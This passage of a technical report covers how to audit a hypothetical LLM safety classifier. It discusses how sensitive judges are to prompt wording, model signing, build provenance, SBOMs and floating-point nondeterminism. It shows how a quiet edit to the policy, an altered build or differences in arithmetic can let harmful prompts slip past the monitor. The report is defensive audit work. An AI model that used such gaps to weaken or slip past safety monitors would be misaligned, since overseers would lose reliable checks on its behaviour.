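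Xinran Zhang (2026) found larger effects in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* She gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve differently worded judging prompts with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that it labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Even among prompts that differed only in surface wording, the share varied by as much as 20.1 percentage points. Copyright requests seem to account for most of this variation. The share labelled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the prompts for copyright, compared with 4.3 for chemical and biological weapons and none for harassment. The effect of editing a prompt may therefore depend heavily on how clear-cut the examples are.

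*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports a milder result for general models used as moderators. In 11 of 12 tests, rewording the instructions did not change whether a model mainly flagged too much or missed too much. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" reversed this tendency in four. The measure is coarse, since many individual decisions can change without reversing the overall tendency.

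### Model signing

Checksums are useful only if the auditor knows that they came from the right person. Model signing attaches an identity to them. It works as follows:

1. The publisher's software computes a checksum for every file in the model's folder and writes the paths and checksums into a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes.
2. The publisher signs the manifest. This can involve an ordinary cryptographic key, a certificate or Sigstore, a free service that links a signature to an account such as a work email address.
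3. The verifier's software recomputes the checksums, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

The verifier also has to decide whose signature to accept. With the command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the verifier enters the expected identity and its provider, such as Google or GitHub. Without this check, a model that an attacker altered and signed with another account could pass verification.

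A valid signature is good evidence that the files are the ones the publisher signed, but not that they are safe or came from a particular training run. It covers only the files in the folder, so if the policy and threshold are stored elsewhere, the developer can edit them without invalidating the signature. If a volunteer quantizes the model, the publisher's signature won't match the new file.

Tools for signing models are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, for models of any format or size. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) presented a common format for the signatures. By May 2026, the software had reached version 1.1.1 (OpenSSF, *model-signing 1.1.1*), which also supports keys stored on hardware devices.

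Adoption is harder to judge. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NGC and Google's Kaggle have both integrated the format. In late 2026, these were still the clearest examples, and both companies had helped develop the format. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that an open-weight classifier comes with a signature, and may have to rely on a commit and checksums recorded at the time of the test.

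### A complete manifest

The following manifest describes the hypothetical classifier. In this deployment, the operator supplies the model and policy from separate folders when the container starts, so updating them doesn't require rebuilding the image. The identifiers are invented, and most are shortened.

```text
container image        sha256:91c4e07d…   linux/amd64
python lockfile        sha256:d27f5a18…   pylock.toml
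wrapper and parser     sha256:6be0913c…   guard.py
model repository       example-org/example-guard-8b
model commit           5f0c2e7a9b1d4c3e8f6a7b2c1d0e9f8a7b6c5d4e
weights, part 1        sha256:a80d3f62…   model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
weights, part 2        sha256:17e9c5b4…   model-00002-of-00004.safetensors
weights, part 3        sha256:f3620ad8…   model-00003-of-00004.safetensors
weights, part 4        sha256:4cb71e95…   model-00004-of-00004.safetensors
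model configuration    sha256:2d58f0a3…   config.json
tokenizer              sha256:b96e4c17…   tokenizer.json
tokenizer settings     sha256:08af72de…   tokenizer_config.json
chat template          sha256:e5134b9c…   chat_template.jinja
model code             none (trust_remote_code off)
policy text            sha256:7c20d8ef…   policy.txt
filled-in test prompt  sha256:39fa61b2…
score                  probability of "unsafe" at first answer token
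threshold              flag at 0.5 or above
missing score          block
number format          bfloat16
host                   Nvidia H100, driver 580.65.06, Linux 6.8.0
audit set              sha256:c41b87f6…   10,000 prompts
```

The "filled-in test prompt" is the exact text the model receives for one sample prompt, after the software has inserted the policy and conversation into the template. Its checksum can reveal a mistake in how the software combines the files, even when each file is correct. *RSI-Master* (2026), a system for automated experiments on models, similarly keeps filled-in prompts and checksums of templates and weights.

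If a developer calls the model through a hosted service, most lines of this inventory will be blank, and the provider may change the model without telling anyone. Standard inventory formats exist, but a plain text file is enough for an auditor to compare two versions.

Suppose that policy.txt contains the sentence "Flag requests for instructions that would help someone make a weapon." After the audit, an engineer adds "unless the request is clearly fictional" and restarts the service. An auditor who compares the new deployment with the old one would find the following:

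| Item | At the audit | After the edit | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy 2.2.3 wheel | 3b787adb… | 3b787adb… | Yes |
| All other package files | As in the lockfile | As in the lockfile | Yes |
| Lockfile | d27f5a18… | d27f5a18… | Yes |
| Container image | 91c4e07d… | 91c4e07d… | Yes |
| Weights, all four parts | As in the manifest | As in the manifest | Yes |
| Policy text | 7c20d8ef… | 52e6b30a… | **No** |
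| Filled-in test prompt | 39fa61b2… | d80c95f7… | **No** |

Installing from the lockfile would succeed without a warning because no package has changed. If 50 of the 2,000 harmful prompts ask for weapon instructions as part of a story, and the classifier stops flagging 20 of them, it would catch 1,820 of the 2,000, or 91.0%, and fail the audit.

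## Provenance records and software bills of materials

The manifest in the previous section identifies the hypothetical classifier's files, but not who built the container image, which source code it came from, or what else it contains. Other records can help an auditor find this out, but people often confuse them with one another and with lockfiles because all of them can contain package names and checksums.

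| Document | Question it answers | False assurance it can create |
|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | Which packages should the installer fetch? | "The running service has these packages" |
| SBOM (software bill of materials) | Which components does the software contain? | "Anything missing from the list is missing from the software" |
| Provenance record | Who built this, from what inputs and by what process? | "The inputs were safe" |
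| Signature | Who vouches for these exact bytes? | "What they vouch for is true" |

An accurate document can still mislead readers. An accurate provenance record for the backdoored XZ Utils library, for example, would have named the release archive that contained the malicious code. A malicious release can also have a genuine signature if the attacker controls the system that signs it.

### From build request to verification

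SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for protecting software from tampering between the source code and the user. It defines what a provenance record should contain and recommends writing it as an in-toto attestation. in-toto is a more general framework for signed statements about software. Each statement has a subject (the name and checksum of an artifact), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself).

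For the hypothetical classifier, the process would be:

1. The developer asks a build platform for a new image and gives it the external parameters, here the repository, the commit and the path of the Dockerfile.
2. The platform's control plane, which the developer's build steps shouldn't be able to alter, fetches the first inputs and starts a separate environment.
3. The Dockerfile's commands run in that environment, where they may download more packages, and produce the image.
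4. The control plane writes the statement and signs it.
5. The auditor, or anyone else who has the image, checks the statement against it.

Simplified and with invented values, the statement might contain:

```text
subject              guard image, sha256:91c4e07d…
predicate type       SLSA provenance, version 1
build type           container image from a Dockerfile
repository           example-org/guard-service
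commit               c83d19f2…
known dependencies   Python base image, sha256:4f7a02be…
builder              Example Build Service, hosted
```

In step 5, the auditor first computes the image's digest and looks for it in the record's subject. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification then recommends checking that the signature is valid, that the builder is on a list of trusted ones, and that the build type and external parameters match the expected values. For the last check, the auditor must have learned the expected values independently. An auditor who doesn't know which repository is the official one could accept a valid record of a build from another repository.

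A malicious build can pass even a careful provenance check. The guardrails-ai attacker triggered the project's own workflows, so a provenance record from those workflows could well have named the right builder and repository.

A provenance record is also a poor inventory. Under SLSA, builders need only list dependencies on a best-effort basis, so the record may omit the packages that pip downloads in step 3. The image's record doesn't cover the model and policy, which the operator supplies separately.

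### The build levels

SLSA's *Build* track has four levels, counting zero.

| Level | What the developer has to do | What the build platform has to do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Follow a consistent process and distribute the provenance | Generate provenance automatically | Mistakes |
| 2 | Use a hosted platform | Also sign the provenance itself | Tampering after the build |
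| 3 | Use a hardened hosted platform | Also isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

None of SLSA's build levels requires reproducible builds or pinned dependencies, so a build that installs whatever version of NumPy is newest that day could reach Level 3. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required pinned dependencies, a complete list of inputs and reproducible builds. SLSA now describes these as possible requirements for a future Level 4. Version 1.2 is still current, according to SLSA's *Tracks*, and its build levels stop at Level 3.

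SLSA Level 1 provides little assurance in an independent audit because the provenance record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. At Levels 2 and 3, the assurance depends heavily on who runs the build platform. If the developer runs it, the auditor still relies on the developer's honesty, even if the platform is well protected against outsiders. SLSA explicitly does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software.

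An SLSA level applies to one build, not to the packages that went into it, so a Level 3 image could contain a PyTorch wheel with no provenance. SLSA defends this choice on practical grounds, since a project otherwise couldn't reach a level until all its dependencies had.

### One hardened builder or several independent ones

An auditor could ask several parties to build the image and compare the results, rather than rely on one well-protected platform. This would expose an attack like the one on SolarWinds, in which attackers compromised the company's build platform and inserted malicious code during each build. A signed record from that platform would have been misleading, but a clean build elsewhere would have produced different files.

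The benefit depends heavily on the builders being independent. Suppose each of three builders has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the risks are unrelated, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.01³, or one in a million. If there is also a 0.1% chance that a flaw in shared software lets an attacker compromise all three at once, the combined risk is about a thousand times higher. SLSA warns about this situation, where all the rebuilders run the same pipeline.

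Rebuilding also has practical obstacles. Solarin's test showed that most Dockerfiles don't produce identical images, so most developers would have to fix theirs first. A company with private wrapper code would have to show it to every rebuilder. A hardened builder avoids both problems, because it can sign a record for an image that nobody can reproduce, and the source code can stay private.

A hosted builder run by someone other than the developer is therefore the sensible default for most classifiers. An independent rebuild is worth the extra work if the auditor suspects the builder or has to vouch for where the software came from. A rebuild can also be done years later if the developer keeps the image and all its inputs, while an ordinary provenance record has to come from the original build.

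### Transparency logs

A developer with a signing key could sign a new manifest today and date it last year. A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a list, usually public, that people can add to, but nobody can change or delete an entry without leaving evidence. Sigstore runs a widely used log called Rekor. In one example, SLSA's verification tool outputs the record's entry number in Rekor, along with the builder and the commit.

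The log computes a checksum for each entry, then one for each pair of neighbouring checksums, and repeats the pairing until a single checksum, called the root, is left. Changing an old entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring checksum at each step, and the auditor recomputes the root. For a log with 9.7 million entries, the operator supplies at most 24 checksums, because 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million.

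The operator signs each new root and can prove in a similar way that a later version of the log contains everything in an earlier one. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so observers have to compare the roots they receive.

A log entry is good evidence that a record existed by a certain time, but no evidence that the record is true. A log would accept a malicious release signed with a genuine key. The project's maintainers might notice an entry they didn't make, but only if somebody is monitoring the log. A developer could also log ten manifests before an audit and later present the most convenient one. To prevent this, the auditor should receive the entry number before the test begins. Public entries can reveal the signer's email address or the name of a private repository, so some companies will prefer to run their own log or have the auditor keep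 the record.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Most SBOMs use one of two formats, SPDX or CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) dates the release of SPDX 3.0 to 16 April 2024. That version added two optional sets of fields, called profiles. The AI profile covers a model's identity, architecture, training, evaluation and risks, and the Dataset profile covers data. CycloneDX instead treats a model as a type of component and can attach a model card to it. People call an SBOM with fields like these an AIBOM.

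For a classifier, the formats compare as follows.

| | SPDX 3 with the AI and Dataset profiles | CycloneDX with machine-learning fields |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Separate entries, linked to the model as training or test data | Separate entries or descriptions, linked from the model card |
| Weights | An entry for the model or its files, with checksums | A component of type "machine-learning-model", with checksums |
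| Threshold | A field for the threshold used to compute a reported metric | No dedicated field, but developers can add custom properties |
| Policy text | An ordinary file with a checksum | An ordinary file with a checksum |
| Hardware | An entry labelled as a device | A component of type "device" |
| Arithmetic settings, such as TF32 | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

SPDX handles thresholds slightly better, but its field records the threshold used in a test, not the one used by the running service. The hypothetical classifier's SBOM could correctly list 0.5 as the threshold for the 92.0% catch rate while an operator starts the service with 0.6. Both formats can hold almost anything as free text or custom fields, so the choice of format matters less than whether the developer fills in the SBOM and keeps it current. Custom fields are less useful to an auditor's software, which won't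 be able to interpret them.

### Official guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organizations in the US government and other countries updated the general guidance on 29 July 2026. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* replaces a US list from July 2021 and has 17 data fields, nine about the SBOM itself and eight about each component. The new fields include the component's checksum, the tool that made the SBOM, a signature and the "generation context", meaning whether the tool ran before, during or after the build. Under the guidance, SBOM authors should also distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding.

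A classifier's developer could follow all of CISA's guidance and still leave out the parts that matter most. CISA lets SBOM authors exclude files that aren't code, although they may choose to include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. It also asks for the checksum of an "executable component artifact", which doesn't clearly include weights or policy text. The guidance adds no fields for AI and refers readers to separate guidance from the G7.

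The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published that guidance on 12 May. The guidance builds on an earlier outline, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new list has seven groups of elements, covering the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. It includes checksums for models and datasets, and a link to a hardware inventory if one exists. But it has no separate element for a decision threshold, a prompt template or a policy text. In the SBOM of a larger chatbot system, the whole classifier might appear only under security controls, where the working group gives "input/output filters" as an example.

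Neither document is binding. CISA states that its list creates no new requirements, and the G7 group calls its elements "not mandatory". *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the G7 guidance with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once they take effect. In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI expects the G7 list to be revised as the technology develops.

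The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, with full compliance due by December 2027. Manufacturers don't have to publish the SBOM, so an outside auditor may need a contract to see it. The Act may not cover a classifier that a company offers only as an online service.

### How far SBOM generators agree

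Developers almost always produce SBOMs with a generator program, and different generators can give very different results for the same software. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three common generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured what share of its packages each generator listed.

| Generator | JavaScript | Rust | JavaScript components with a checksum |
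|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | 98.2% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | 0% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | 0% |

The low JavaScript figures look worse than they are because Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, which are packages used for testing or building that don't normally run in the finished service. For one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. That is 31% of the lockfile, but it could be a complete list of what users run. Syft did include development packages for some other JavaScript projects, depending on the package manager, so readers can't assume that all its SBOMs follow the same rule.

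Some omissions were mistakes, such as cdxgen skipping every lockfile in a folder called "examples". When there was no lockfile, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, and cdxgen found only 3.2% of the packages in Rust projects. An empty SBOM can therefore mean that the generator had no lockfile to read, even if the software has hundreds of dependencies.

cdxgen's checksums also need careful reading. Prado and colleagues ran it on source code with installation turned off, so the checksums presumably came from the lockfiles and not from installed packages. Such an SBOM is really a lockfile in another format. It lists what an installer should fetch, which is why the generation context matters.

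These results are for JavaScript and Rust, but tools for Python have similar faults. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found tools that ignore the lockfile, leave out packages without a pinned version, or guess the version. If a project followed Qwen's instructions, a tool that skips unpinned packages would omit even Transformers, the library that loads the model. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports that 74.4% of the dependencies in one of its datasets had no explicit version, and that all the tools it tested were less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) recommends using lockfiles to fix incomplete lists, but adds that some tools read lockfiles incorrectly.

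Many popular container images also contain manually installed software that common SBOM generators overlook, according to *Software Dark Matter* (2026). The hypothetical classifier's guard.py could be missed this way, because the Dockerfile copies it in without a package manager. The paper cites a comparison by Imtiaz and colleagues in which nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies for one application. Part of that range comes from differences in the scanners' vulnerability databases, so it overstates how much their inventories differ.

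CISA is more optimistic. It justifies one of its changes by saying that tools have improved so much that "recipients can expect SBOM data to be accurate". It also wants recipients to be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the SBOM doesn't list the vulnerable component. The measurements suggest that this is a reasonable goal, but that it isn't safe to assume it has been met, at least until someone has compared the SBOM with the software itself.

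The main problem with SBOMs for AI models (AIBOMs) is that entries exist but contain little information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated 97,940 AIBOMs from Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100, and the highest was 68.70. All had the fields the format requires, but on average they had less than 20% of the model-card information. Only 39% named a dataset. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 descriptions had meaningful content.

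The generator can only use what publishers have written, so these scores mostly measure documentation on Hugging Face. A filled-in field also counts toward the score even if it is wrong. Erfan and colleagues mention a tool called AIBoMGen that instead records datasets, software and checksums during training and then signs the result. That should be much more reliable, but an auditor can't do it for a model that someone else has already trained.

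### Records for the hypothetical classifier

The following records from the hypothetical developer would be enough for an auditor to trace the audit's result back to the source code.

| Record | When to produce it | Who produces it | Checksum that ties it to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | When the developer approves the dependencies | Locking tool | Its own checksum, in the manifest |
| Provenance record | During the image build | Hosted builder | Image digest |
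| SBOM | Right after the build, from the finished image | SBOM generator | Image digest |
| Manifest | At the start of the test, from the files that the service loaded | Developer, with the auditor watching if possible | Its own checksum, in the audit record |
| Audit record | Right after the test | Auditor | Checksums of the manifest, the audit set and the file of 10,000 decisions |

The accuracy of these records depends on when they are made and what they are made from. An SBOM made from the source code before the build would miss the system packages, and one made months later might describe a different image. A manifest made from the developer's working folder could include a policy text that the service never loaded.

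The developer should store the SBOM next to the image, not inside it. An SBOM inside the image can't contain the image's digest, because adding the digest would change it. The developer can link the SBOM to the image by putting it in an in-toto statement with the image digest as its subject. The SBOM generator will probably miss guard.py, so the developer should add that file by hand with its checksum. Comparing the SBOM with the lockfile is a quick test of both, and a Python package that appears in only one needs an explanation.

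Either SBOM format would do, so it makes sense to use the one the generator supports best. The threshold, policy and hardware belong in the manifest, where the auditor can read them without knowing which custom fields the developer chose. The builder should meet at least Level 2, or Level 3 if the hosting company offers it. The auditor should sign the audit record and enter its checksum in a transparency log, so that neither side can replace the record unnoticed.

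When the records are linked this way, each change affects only some of them. If an engineer edits policy.txt, the image's provenance record and SBOM are still valid, but the manifest no longer matches and the auditor has to run the test again. If the engineer updates NumPy, the developer needs a new lockfile, image, provenance record, SBOM and manifest before the next test. If a developer can keep only one record besides the files themselves, it should be the manifest, because it is the only one that covers the model, the policy and the threshold.

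## Why the same build can give different results

Suppose an auditor has every file in the hypothetical classifier's manifest and all the checksums match, but the rerun catches 1,838 harmful prompts instead of 1,840. This can happen even if nobody made a mistake. Computers round most of the numbers they calculate with, and the rounding depends on conditions that file checksums don't cover, such as the type of GPU or the number of prompts it processes together.

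### Rounding and the order of a sum

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates this with a format that keeps three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which the format rounds to 1250.

Because of this rounding, the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In the same three-digit format, 1000 + 4 + 4 can equal 1000 or 1010. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If the two fours are added first, they make 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

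Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a real example in BF16, a 16-bit format that many language models use. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then 1, gives about 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 and 1 first, and then 0.0027, gives exactly 1. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps more digits, so both orders give the same answer.

| Format | Binary digits kept after the first | Next number above 1 |
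|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 23 | 1.00000012 |
| FP16 | 10 | 1.00098 |
| TF32 (for numbers about to be multiplied) | 10 | 1.00098 |
| BF16 | 7 | 1.0078 |

A model with eight billion parameters does billions of multiplications and additions for each prompt. Most of these are in matrix multiplications, where each result is a sum of thousands of products. Several ordinary changes can affect the order in which the products are added or how the results are rounded.

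| Change | Effect on the arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Batch size (how many prompts the GPU processes together) | The GPU may divide each sum differently |
| GPU type | Different routines and circuits do the work, in a different order and sometimes with different rounding |
| Number of GPUs | Each GPU may compute part of a sum, which changes the order |
| Precision setting | The GPU keeps more or fewer digits of each number |
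| Serving engine (the software that runs the model, such as vLLM) | Another engine has its own GPU routines and default settings |

### Batch size

Some GPU operations give results that depend on which thread finishes first, but computing a language model's output doesn't require any of them. People often blame thread timing anyway when a model gives different answers at temperature zero. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if it added their results in whatever order they finished, the sum could vary from run to run. Yuan and colleagues' paper includes a version of this explanation, which Thinking Machines Lab quotes and disputes. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time.

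According to Thinking Machines Lab, the main cause is that the batch size keeps changing. With a large batch, each GPU core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the GPU routine splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. In the three-digit example, one core adding from left to right would get 1000, but if a second core added the two fours separately, the combined result would be 1010.

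A GPU routine is "batch-invariant" if its result for one prompt is the same whatever the batch size. Standard matrix multiplication usually isn't. Thinking Machines Lab computed one row of a product by itself and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results differed, although repeating either calculation always gave the same numbers. A server can therefore be deterministic, always giving the same answers to the same set of simultaneous requests, while each user's results still depend on how many other people are using it.

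Thinking Machines Lab showed the effect by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero, which produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were the same.

This is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in that test, because removing it removed all the variation. However, the test covered only one prompt and one model, and a commercial service may also move requests between different GPUs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that batch-invariant routines still depend on the type of GPU, so they wouldn't prevent variation caused by those moves.

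The way an engine divides up a single prompt also matters. Many engines use prefix caching, which saves the work done on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt starts the same way. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) cites a study by Patodiya in which repeated runs diverged with prefix caching but matched exactly without it. Prefix caching suits safety classifiers well because every prompt begins with the same instructions and policy. An auditor who turns the cache off may therefore get slightly different scores from a developer who leaves it on.

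### Batch size compared with other causes

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured several causes separately on the same 2,400 decisions. They tested two Cloudflare models, Clef-flash (9 billion parameters) and Clef (27 billion). The models choose one option from a fixed list, for example to identify what a bank's customer wants. They aren't safety classifiers, but they also turn scores into decisions without writing any text first.

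| What changed | Flips, Clef-flash | Flips, Clef |
|---|---|---|
| Restarted llama.cpp, in BF16 | 0 | 0 |
| Restarted vLLM, in BF16 | 0 | 4 |
| Restarted vLLM, in a 4-bit format | 20 | 22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Engine, from Transformers to vLLM | 8 | 13 |
| GPU routine for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| Number format, from BF16 to FP8 | 51 | 39 |
| Number format, from BF16 to 4-bit | 139 | 136 |

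Changing the batch size had about the same effect as changing the engine, so an auditor who matches the developer's batch size but uses another engine should still expect some flips. This is consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's account, which is about a server whose engine stays the same from one request to the next.

The restarts are more surprising because no settings had changed. Blagojevich and Sunderland mention a possible explanation from a vLLM bug report. When the engine starts, it can time several versions of a GPU routine and keep the fastest, so the version may differ between launches. Timing could therefore affect the results through this choice at startup, but not while the server is adding numbers.

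The change in GPU routine is a good reason to use a complete lockfile. For one type of layer in these models, the Transformers library uses one of three implementations, depending on which packages it can import. The version used in the study did not report which one was running. An auditor who installed one extra package, or left one out, could get different decisions from identical model files.

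Most of the flips did not show up in the accuracy figures. On the full set of 31,275 public questions, a 4-bit version of Clef got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 of its decisions changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. The exact rates may not apply elsewhere, since Blagojevich and Sunderland used one type of Nvidia machine, and the 2,400 decisions were the first 200 from each of 12 tasks rather than a random sample.

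*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) reports smaller effects for text classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2, two small, older language models. Moving them from an Nvidia GPU to an AMD CPU changed no labels in 128 comparisons for each model family. Using 8-bit numbers on the GPU changed one label in 192. These samples are too small to rule out rare label changes. If the move to a CPU changed 0.5% of labels, a sample of 128 would still show no changes about half the time.

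### When a decision can flip

A simple condition determines which decisions can flip. Suppose that a classifier flags every prompt with a score s at or above a threshold t. On another machine, the same prompt gets the score s + δ, where δ is the score error caused by different arithmetic. A decision can flip in two ways:

- The classifier flagged the prompt before but lets it through now. Then s ≥ t and s + δ < t, so δ is negative and its size is greater than s − t.
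- The classifier let the prompt through before but flags it now. Then s < t and s + δ ≥ t, so δ is positive and at least t − s.

In both cases, the error is at least as large as the distance from the score to the threshold:

$$|\delta| \ge |s - t|$$

An error flips a prompt's classification only if it pushes the score towards the threshold and is large enough to cross it. With a threshold of 0.5 and errors of at most 0.002 in either direction, a prompt that scores 0.501 flips if the error is below −0.001, while one that scores 0.71 can't flip.

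An auditor can bound the effect of rounding differences without knowing exactly how another machine rounds. Suppose that no score in the hypothetical audit changes by more than 0.002, and 12 of the 10,000 prompts score between 0.498 and 0.502. At most 12 decisions can then flip. If five of the 12 are harmful prompts just above the threshold, in the worst case all five drop below it and no other harmful prompts rise above it. The classifier would then catch 1,835 harmful prompts and fail.

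Errors in one direction shift a catch rate more than errors in both directions, which tend to cancel out. Zhang and Chu saw a clear case on an Apple M5 chip, where the default setting cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. A small neural network that predicted whether people had jobs flipped 31 decisions under this setting, all in the same direction. An auditor therefore needs to check the direction of the flips as well as their number.

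### Classifiers that write their reasoning first

If a classifier reads its score from its first token, small rounding errors can flip the label only on borderline prompts. These errors can matter more when the classifier writes out its reasoning before giving a label. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token at each step. If rounding reverses the order of the top two, it picks a different token, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on the changed text.

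In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run with a different configuration, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. A change like this is harmless in many sentences. But a safety classifier that is classifying a story containing weapon instructions might start its reasoning with "The story" in one run and "The instructions" in another. It could then reach opposite labels, with high confidence each time.

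This is more likely to happen with longer reasoning. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites measurements on five models in which changing the batch flipped 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens. If flips were independent, a classifier that writes 200 tokens of reasoning would have a 45% to 93% chance of at least one changed token, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a single-token label. This estimate is rough because flips are concentrated where the model is unsure, and many changed tokens don't affect the label.

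Yuan and colleagues tested four language models on maths and programming problems at temperature zero, with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 combinations, while in FP32 its accuracy did not vary. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth more than three points. On a benchmark of 500 maths problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point in BF16, although more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere in their text.

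The number format can change the generated text even on the same GPU. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters in both BF16 and FP16. Depending on the model and benchmark, 49% to 100% of the answers differed between formats. In one group of tests, half of the divergences occurred where BF16 gave the top two tokens exactly equal scores. For one model, switching formats changed whether the final answer was right on 19% of the maths problems.

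Du and colleagues also found that PyTorch's deterministic settings made repeated runs identical within each number format but didn't make results match between the two formats. If a developer says the classifier ran in deterministic mode, an auditor still needs to know the number format.

The serving engine can have an even larger effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared Transformers with five other engines, using the same weights, GPU, prompts and number format, and a batch size of one. A reasoning model with seven billion parameters scored 78.5% on 1,319 maths problems with Transformers but 61.9% with Ollama, and its answers differed between the two engines on 27% of the problems. A smaller Qwen model's scores on the same problems differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between any two engines.

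Pape and colleagues traced some of the variation to the engines' default settings, which users can correct, rather than to rounding. They also reviewed 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report the engine and related software. If a developer's audit report also omits these details, an auditor could easily choose another engine without realizing that the choice matters.

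A reasoning classifier's scores can make it look more stable than it is. As described earlier, one such classifier had 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so hardly any were near the threshold of 0.5. But each score depends on the reasoning before it, so if the reasoning changes, the score can jump from zero to one and flip the decision.

### Decisions in Zhang and Chu's fairness audits

Zhang and Chu's study of how arithmetic affects an audit is particularly thorough. Besides the TF32 test described earlier, they tried other number formats and engines, keeping the records, thresholds and audit code the same. They set the thresholds before scoring any test records and ran nearly every setup at least twice.

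Their main language model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has four billion parameters. They gave it each record from the income, employment, mortgage and hospital tasks as text, followed by a question that named two possible answers. They calculated the score from the first token of each answer, which is equivalent to Google's formula with T = 1 and α = 0.

The following table shows how many of 204,204 decisions flipped on an Nvidia H100 GPU compared with FP64, a 64-bit format with even less rounding than FP32. "Strict FP32" means 32-bit arithmetic without shortcuts such as TF32.

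| Setup | Flips | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict FP32 | 0 | 0% |
| TF32 | 41 | 0.02% |
| BF16, run with vLLM | 448 | 0.22% |
| BF16, run with Transformers | 586 | 0.29% |
| FP8, run with vLLM | 3,654 | 1.79% |

Strict FP32 and TF32 use the same model files, so the 41 flips between them come from the arithmetic alone. The BF16 and FP8 setups also change the GPU routines, the engine or the precision of the weights, so Zhang and Chu attribute the flips in those setups to the whole configuration, not just to rounding.

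Each setup flipped the same decisions when rerun. A developer could run a classifier twice in FP8, get identical decisions and reasonably conclude that the result was reproducible. An auditor running the same classifier in strict FP32 could still get thousands of decisions that differ from the developer's.

The flip rate also depends heavily on how many scores lie close to the threshold. FP8 flipped 4.1% of the hospital decisions but less than 0.1% of the employment ones. At the employment threshold, the model selected fewer than one record in a thousand, so probably few scores were close enough for the decision to flip. The hospital threshold was a predicted probability of 0.99977, on a task where the model did little better than chance. Neither threshold would be sensible for a real classifier.

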